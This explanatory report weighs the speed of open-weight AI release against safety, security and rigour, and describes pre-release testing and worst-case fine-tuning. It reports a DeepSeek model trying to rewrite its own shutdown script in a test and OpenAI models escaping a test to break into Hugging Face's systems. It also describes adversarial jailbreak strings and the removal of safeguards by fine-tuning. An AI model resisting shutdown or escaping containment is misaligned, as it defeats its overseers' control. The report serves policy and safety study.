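# Balancing speed of open AI development against safety and security

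## Open AI development and the goals it can conflict with

Open AI development means sharing AI models, and the code, data and tests behind them, so that people outside the original project can use, study and build on them. Its practices come from academic science and open-source software. In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote it, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, CERN, NASA, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models. The founders planned to pool resources and knowledge to "accelerate responsible innovation in AI while ensuring scientific rigor, trust, safety, security", along with diversity and economic competitiveness.

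That promise includes several goals that can conflict. For example, a lab can't both publish a model the day training ends and wait until outsiders have repeated its results. The founders listed their goals without ranking them. They planned to offer a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools as well as "highly capable" open models. Most of the disagreement about openness concerns highly capable models that nobody can switch off, which might endanger people in a way that free testing tools rarely do.

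### What makes a model open

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, usually by fine-tuning. This means training the model further, for instance to make it better at taking medical notes or at a language with few speakers.

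A closed model's developer keeps its weights private. Customers get hosted access, which means they send requests to the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor, limit or stop their use of the model. Anthropic's Claude works this way. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation.

People often use "open source" too loosely, for any model that can be downloaded. None of sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Some releases fall in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

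*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "open": completeness, which is how many of a model's parts the developer has shared, and openness, which is what the licence lets others do with them. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 2, for example, but the licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on Llama 2's outputs. Such terms are important to businesses but matter much less for safety, because someone planning serious harm will ignore them.

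As of late 2026, Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Amazon and NVIDIA release open weights in the United States, as does Mistral in France. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model about three months behind the closed ones. Fully open models come mainly from research groups such as Ai2, which makes OLMo, and the Marin project.

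### What each shared part lets a stranger do

Developers can share more than a model's weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what each component of an AI system would allow an outsider to do. The table summarizes the answers.

| What the developer shares | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| Papers | Learn which training techniques worked, and try them at their own expense |
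| Training code | Rebuild the model's design and train it from scratch, given data and enough computing power |
| Training data | Examine what the model learned from; with the training code, train it again |
| Weights, with the code for the model's design | Run the finished model and fine-tune it, at very low computing cost |
| Inference code (the program that runs the model) | Produce outputs, and see how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
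| Tests and test data | See how the developer measured the model, and repeat the measurement |

Someone who has only a model's code and training data still has to train the model, which is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Weights are the result of that training. Someone who has them needs only the code to run them, which a programmer can write or have a chatbot write.

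The weights are the part of a model release that is easiest to misuse, but they are among the least useful parts to a scientist. Someone with only the weights can test a model's behaviour but will struggle to explain where it came from, because the explanation lies partly in the training data. White and colleagues list 17 components of a complete release, in three classes. They found that most developers shared only the design and the final weights, withholding much of what others would need to check their work.

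### Speed, and the goals it competes with

Speed of research is how quickly people get from a question to a result that others can build on. Open weights speed up research because a university group can start from a finished model that it could not have afforded to train. Speed of release is how soon a developer makes a finished model available to the public. Speed of adoption is how soon organisations put the model to real use.

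Releasing an open model quickly does not guarantee that developers will adopt it quickly. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached live use in a product or service 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributed this gap to missing tools rather than weak models. About a quarter of the developers named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge, second only to computing costs. For them, at least, unfinished safety and security work was one of the things slowing adoption.

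**Safety** means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through its own behaviour. Checking for it delays release, and open weights need a separate check. In late November 2026 the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in a test. The rate was 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights get the model without those guardrails, so testing only the guarded version would have missed the higher rate. About a week later DeepSeek announced that it would approve hosted use and open weights separately, with closer scrutiny of its most capable models before anyone can download them. This will presumably delay some releases.

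Openness can also serve safety. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Outsiders needed open weights to find this industry-wide weakness. But attackers can run the same search, so Seger and colleagues count the episode among the risks of openness.

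**Security** means protecting models, software and the systems around them from attack, theft and tampering. This goal conflicted with speed in early 2023, when Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case. A week later, the weights had leaked onto the public internet. Hosted access would have let Meta keep control of the weights, but researchers could have done less with the model.

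Open weights can also help companies secure their software. Mistral's Large 4 model scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching real memory bugs in open-source programs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that some customers already use it to probe their own applications for ways in. A company that runs the model on its own machines can do this without sending a list of its weak points to an outside provider, though the same skill would also be useful to an intruder.

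**Scientific rigour** means that others can check and reproduce a result. Large 4 illustrates how haste weakens it. Mistral showed a preview, trained the model for three more weeks and then published the weights. In that time, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The extra training was good for users, but anyone who had carefully evaluated the preview now had results for a model that Mistral had replaced.

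Openness can make research more rigorous by letting outsiders check claims about a model. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a fully open model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. An outsider who doubts a claim about that model can search the training data for the test questions or rerun part of the training. Neither check can be done directly with the weights alone.

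### Why nobody can take weights back

Releasing a model's weights to the public has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it, because the developer cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a determined one needs only a single copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

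A developer that releases a model openly gives up several controls. A provider of hosted access can see what customers ask for, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can offer fine-tuning and still inspect the examples that customers want to train on. When someone finds a flaw, it can quickly fix the model for every user. After an open release, people can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it, fine-tune it on any data and remove its safety filters. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting one line of code, because the filter was in the program around the model and not in the weights.

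A less obvious loss is control over repairs. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Companies that built the old version into their products keep its flaws until they choose to update, and a user who wants the flaw has good reason not to update.

These losses are easy to observe. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* directory listed about 7.5 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and about 1.7 million for a single altered copy labelled "uncensored". The label usually means that someone has trained or edited out the model's refusals, and Alibaba has no practical way to withdraw the copy. Download counts don't measure how people used it, and many users probably just find refusals annoying.

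Users also value the permanence of an open release. A hospital or small company that relies on hosted access depends on the provider's prices and its willingness to keep the model running. The provider cannot switch off a downloaded copy, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Users have this independence because the developer has given up control, so a better licence or download page cannot restore that control without reducing their independence.

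### The norm of openness and the first doubts

AI researchers routinely shared their work long before chatbots could be downloaded. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) described a strong norm of openness. Researchers had protested when a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, put its articles behind a paywall, and leading conferences were starting to demand code and datasets along with papers. Researchers had both practical and moral reasons for sharing, which spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists build on each other's results. In practice, however, few labs always published systems that others could run, often for commercial reasons or for lack of time.

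The doubts about open AI development were about misuse, which biologists and computer security researchers had worried about for much longer. Whittlestone and Ovadya found a conflict between openness and preventing misuse in the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles called for restricting open access when misuse was highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, while another held that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". The conflict became a practical one in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". It later released the model in stages. Some researchers welcomed the caution, while others thought it was futile or a way of generating hype.

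Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of this disagreement came from differing beliefs about the world, though some people value openness for its own sake. Researchers disagreed about the risks, since misuse can do harm but secrecy can concentrate power in a few rich labs and countries. They also disagreed about whether holding back a release works, since a rival may release the same thing anyway, but even a short delay can give people time to build defences. And they disagreed about how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive, and so about whether new publishing habits were worth the trouble yet.

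Events have mostly settled that last disagreement. DeepSeek, a company committed to open weights, now treats cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its key risk areas, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The disputes over concentrated power and over whether restraint works remain as contested as they were in 2019.

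Whittlestone and Ovadya broke the decision to publish into what to release, when, and to whom, and asked who should have the authority to decide. They deliberately gave no rule for when to publish. Separating these questions is more useful than choosing between open and closed, particularly for weights, because a developer can widen access after starting with a small group of users but can't restrict it after a public download. They also suggested assessing risks at the start of a research project, when changing course is still easy.

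## The arguments for releasing quickly and for holding back

The dispute over open weights became a public fight in July 2026, after reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Nvidia that asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined that weekend, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By 3 August, Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 names. Anthropic was not among them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a reply on 27 July.

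Many of the signatories stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the developers who use them, according to Lü's *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026). Microsoft rents out the computers, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to list their shares. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. Still, a company's business doesn't fully predict its position, since OpenAI and Google signed despite selling mostly closed models.

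### The case for speed

The signatories' main safety argument is that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. Anyone can study open weights, so outsiders will notice problems that the developer missed, and people can then build safeguards against them. Outside programmers often find and fix bugs in open-source software, which makes this argument plausible.

The last step is the weak one because, while companies usually want their software repaired, someone who wants a model's help with a break-in will keep the old copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well. So outside examiners probably help most with flaws that hurt the user, such as a tendency to obey instructions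 hidden in a web page, and least with deliberate misuse.

The signatories also argue that attackers already have advanced AI, and that defenders need comparable models to simulate attacks and prepare for them. Axios reported that after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines.

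An alternative is to give verified defenders hosted access to the strongest closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This keeps many attackers out, but it leaves the provider to decide who counts as a defender. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objected that the world can't keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

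The signatories' third safety argument is that a few closed providers become "single points of failure". If most organisations depend on the same handful of companies, a breach at one of them, or a government order against it, affects all its customers at once. In summer 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A customer with downloaded weights could have kept working. Constantin noted that Anthropic had then made much the same argument as the signatories on its own behalf.

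But open models can create a shared weakness. If thousands of products use one set of open weights, a flaw in those weights affects every product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that open development makes it easier for labs to use the same code and algorithms, so their systems may all have the same flaw.

The economic arguments are less contested. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one, use a small model where it is good enough, and switch suppliers if the price rises. The savings vary, though, depending on which closed model is used for comparison. On a set of tests of economically useful work in August 2026, the open model Kimi K3 scored 60 points at $0.84 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.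 The closed model Grok 4.6 scored 61 at the same price as Kimi K3. Open models may have helped to push Grok's price down, which would support the signatories' argument about competition.

### Concentration of power

For many supporters of open weights, the strongest argument is political. If AI becomes essential to work, science and government, whoever controls access to it can decide what everyone else may do and at what price. People who have downloaded a model escape that control. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who led the 2023 study of what each shared component allows, called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (*Media Monitor*, 2026). The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, described the choice as one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

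Critics can share the worry about concentrated power and still doubt that openness would reduce it. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence over AI will follow existing wealth and political power more closely. The same problem applies to open weights. A village school and a large cloud company can download the same file, but only the company can run a million copies. Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that people can use an open model but mostly can't improve on it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, rejected the choice between the industry's "open" and "safe" camps, seeing both as heading for the same future.

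Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian states. He thinks open weights are largely irrelevant to it, since the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open models can reduce a company's power over its customers, but they do little against a state that has better models and never publishes them.

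### The case for caution

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

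He disagreed about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. He thought open weights made such models riskier because the developer loses control of them. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he worried that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

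Astral Codex Ten replied that small disasters will probably come before large ones. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The blog argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a government that sees two people die in an AI-assisted anthrax attack will restrict open models at once. Until then, it argues, supporters of open weights should be allowed to try to prove their case.

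The blog conceded one weakness in this argument. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may go from mildly to extremely dangerous before anyone attempts one. A ban after the first attack would also come too late to stop people from using weights they had already downloaded, so waiting for a warning works better for hosted models.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more urgent case about cyberattacks in *The Defender's Window*, a post published on 17 August 2026. OpenAI had begun releasing its models' cyber skills only to trusted defenders, but open-weight models were only a few months behind. He expected the next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". To show what defenders could do in the time left, he described asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing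 them.

Brockman did not call for a ban, and OpenAI had signed the July letter. He thought AI might eventually favour defenders, because models can learn to write much more secure code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure. But he worried about the period before everyone has done that work. Tests of Kimi K3 in July were reassuring about that model but provided little evidence about its successors. The American and British AI safety institutes tested it on 41 tasks that involve attacking real software, and it never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

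### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Both sides make claims about what researchers call the offence-defence balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what this balance depends on when someone publishes research that others could misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing a model's weights extends this zone to people who could not afford to train a model.

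Like attackers, defenders gain from released knowledge only if they lacked it and can use it. Defenders also need enough people working on a solution, and an effective solution has to exist and reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

A flaw in ordinary software meets these conditions well. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. So telling the software's maker before the public usually helps defenders.

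Publishing a method for making a dangerous new virus could help attackers more than defenders. Few attackers could work out the method themselves, so publication would give some of them an ability they could not get otherwise. Defenders may have no good use for it, because some viruses are hard to vaccinate against. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, for example. Even a working vaccine must be tested, manufactured and given to people before it protects anyone. Publication is more defensible if a treatment could be ready within a reasonable time.

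Some cases fall between these two. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. Fixing this meant replacing the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he was following the norms of computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making the same mistake when they borrowed those norms. Many misuses of AI exploit social customs, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and a software update can't change those customs. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

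It is harder to tell whether defenders or attackers benefit more from an open model that is good at finding software flaws than from the disclosure of any single flaw. Each flaw the model finds may be easy to repair, but it can find flaws in thousands of programs at once, including old ones that nobody maintains, and only a limited number of people can repair them. Releasing the model could help a large company with automatic updates and harm a small hospital with ten-year-old equipment. This is a reason to doubt any claim that open models favour defenders, or attackers, in general.

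### A model of racing teams

Developers don't make release decisions alone, because each of them is watching its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, independent of the other teams' numbers.
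- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

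The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. In the first case, neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and both take full precautions. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from lowering its safety level, so the risk of disaster is zero.

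If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75, and a team with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. The average risk across all possible capabilities is one in three.

In the final case, both teams know both numbers. The stronger team knows that its rival would score 1.2 by dropping all precautions. To stay ahead, it cuts its own safety level to 0.3, which also gives it a score of 1.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have kept full precautions. The average risk in this case is five in twelve, or about 42%.

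The formulas also give the risk for other set-ups. Each row after the first changes one thing about the example:

| Set-up | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Maximum capability of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Open development raises the risk in three ways. Shared weights and code make teams more alike, which resembles lowering the maximum capability. They also let more teams compete. And because anyone can test a published model, rivals know how capable its maker is. But open development also reduces the risk, because a team that can download the winner's model loses less by coming second, which is like lower enmity. The theoretical model doesn't show which effect is larger.

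The model also leaves out much of what makes open release distinctive. It counts only the winner's precautions, whereas anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights. It also gives the race a single finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that coming first may not be worth much if followers can copy cheaply. They still expected pressure to cut corners where the gap between companies is small and being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Many people inside the companies seem to feel this pressure. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

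### Which kinds of openness make a race worse

Bostrom's 2017 paper describes how a closer race would make it harder for developers to pause for safety work. If making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished, a developer with a two-year lead can stop and do it, but one with a two-month lead may lose its place to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

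He also thought openness could improve safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get clearer feedback on capability. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about the public's safety than about the developer's success.

Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods was clearly good, provided that it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He was more doubtful about sharing source code and scientific results, since this could make the race between labs closer. A lab could share them early and stop later, when the danger is greater, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to be open.

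Bostrom was writing mostly about algorithms and code, before training became so expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten, early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open imagined that anyone with the algorithm could become a leading lab. But someone with today's open weights still needs enormous computing power to train a better model. Open weights are therefore less of a threat to a leader's ability to pause than Bostrom's argument might suggest, though people can still misuse the released model.

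### The factual questions behind the dispute

In their July statements, both sides supported testing and neither called for a ban on open weights. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted decisions to be based on tests done before release. Which approach is wiser depends on several factors that people can at least partly measure.

The choice between releasing quickly and holding back depends partly on how much time defenders have before open models catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks and one from the previous November on longer attacks. That put it four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Four months may be plenty of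 time to fix a web browser, but it is very little time to replace hospital equipment or prepare a vaccine.

It is also unclear how much open models add to real attacks. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that attackers use such tools, but not what they could have done without them. Attackers also use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. A company that hosts a model can catch some of the customers who misuse it, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many it misses. For downloaded models, nobody has even a partial count of the people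 who misuse them.

Both arguments also depend on whether restraint by one developer changes what attackers can get. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wrote that AI with advanced cyber skills will "almost certainly" become available worldwide. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a joint warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies to mean that governments can no longer confine these skills to well-meaning users. If so, holding back only delays attackers' access. But Shevlane and Dafoe distrusted the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, because every developer can use it. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

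## Testing a model before its weights are released

Both sides of the July 2026 dispute wanted developers to test their models before release. The developer of a hosted model mainly needs to know how its own service behaves, and it can correct mistakes later. A developer that publishes weights has to predict what other people could build with them.

The work has five steps. The developer lists the threats and the people behind them, tests the model as it stands, tests it with modifications others could make, has outsiders test it, and records the decision. The first step takes few resources, but a mistake there can undermine the later steps that take many more.

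### Deciding whom to guard against

A developer needs to decide which attackers to consider before it chooses its tests. For example, a model that solves a hacking challenge once in 50 tries could be useful to someone with a month to spare and a private copy of the target, but much less useful to someone who must stay unnoticed on a live system.

Few developers precisely describe the attackers who might misuse their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

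Zhang proposed profiling each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The last column of the table applies Zhang's attributes to the attacker assumed in those tests.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Attacker in the gpt-oss study |
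|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Can retrain a model, but can't build one as good from scratch |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Mastery | Can collect specialist training data; otherwise unstated |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Unstated |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can get | Large, lasting facilities | Strong systems for training models; no laboratory mentioned |
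| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | At least $1 million of computing |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Unstated |

OpenAI's description was clearer than most, but it could fit both a lone biologist and a hundred-person organisation, which would need very different help from a model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four broad types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. It also points out that these groups can help each other. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered copy, an ordinary user needs no special skill to run it.

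Zhang's profiles describe one attacker at a time, so they can miss cases where one attacker's work helps another. But the four types combine skill and money, which leaves no obvious place for a small extremist cell with little money but a lot of specialist knowledge and time. A careful developer could write profiles with Zhang's six attributes and then ask which attackers could pass their work on to others.

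This step is desk work, so it probably takes less time than any other. Without it, nobody can tell whose abilities the test results describe, and two labs may think they are measuring the same risk while picturing different attackers. The choice also determines which cases the developer leaves out. For example, OpenAI's definition excluded a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for honest purposes and then publishes the result.

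### Testing the model as it stands

Developers usually start with automated tests, which they can rerun on each new version. One virology test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, is slower, and its results depend on who the experts are. Uplift trials also need volunteers, because they compare people with and without access to a model. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search.

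Automated tests also take preparation, because a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. For one biology test, OpenAI had experts write laboratory procedures that were not available online, then asked 12 biologists with PhDs to answer 52 questions about what had gone wrong in those procedures.

A developer that skips this step won't know how the model behaves for users who never modify it, or how much a later modification added. But these tests can mislead, because a refusal gets the same score as ignorance. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored higher than the human experts.

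The non-profit SaferAI had the same problem with a closed model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cybersecurity test. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks.

### Why refusals don't last

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. This training changes how the model responds but leaves much of its knowledge in place, and further training can undo the training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that people had deliberately removed the safeguards from about 7,000 public models.

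People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data eroded a model's safety training. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore make it less cautious without noticing.

Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove. Saad Hossain, who led a study that tested such safeguards, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that they "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a public model stays safe once anyone can modify it. Developers can also release separate filters with the weights. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls these trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unskilled misuse. Refusals and filters are worth including, but the developer should judge the release on the assumption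 that a determined attacker will disable both.

### Testing what others could turn it into

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains a private copy of the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, and measures how good it has become. The result is an estimate of the most capable version that a particular kind of attacker could make. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to try, or whether they could carry out the rest of an attack.

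The estimate can also be too low, because a more skilled attacker might draw more harmful capabilities out of the model than the testers did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers of open-weight models need to assess the harm their models could do after malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

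Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of test for gpt-oss. Developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace's team instead retrained gpt-oss-120b for the two areas that worried them most, biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third risk, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

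For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web better and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it lagged furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges and blocked websites that listed the solutions. They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches "High" in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

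The retrained biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking ability. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

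According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

The study supports that conclusion for an attacker like the one it assumed, with some reservations. The training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, so a determined team might have done better. The researchers also didn't retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. The cybersecurity result is the most out of date, because poor time management and clumsy tool use are general weaknesses that newer models have partly overcome. A developer can't rely on the 2025 result for a model released today.

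This is likely to be the most expensive step. Fully imitating an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget could cost about a million dollars, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names computing cost as an obstacle to running such tests on many models. A small lab could start by removing the model's refusals and giving it good tools. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. A developer that skips this step entirely will know only how the model behaves for people who don't modify it.

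### Having outsiders test it

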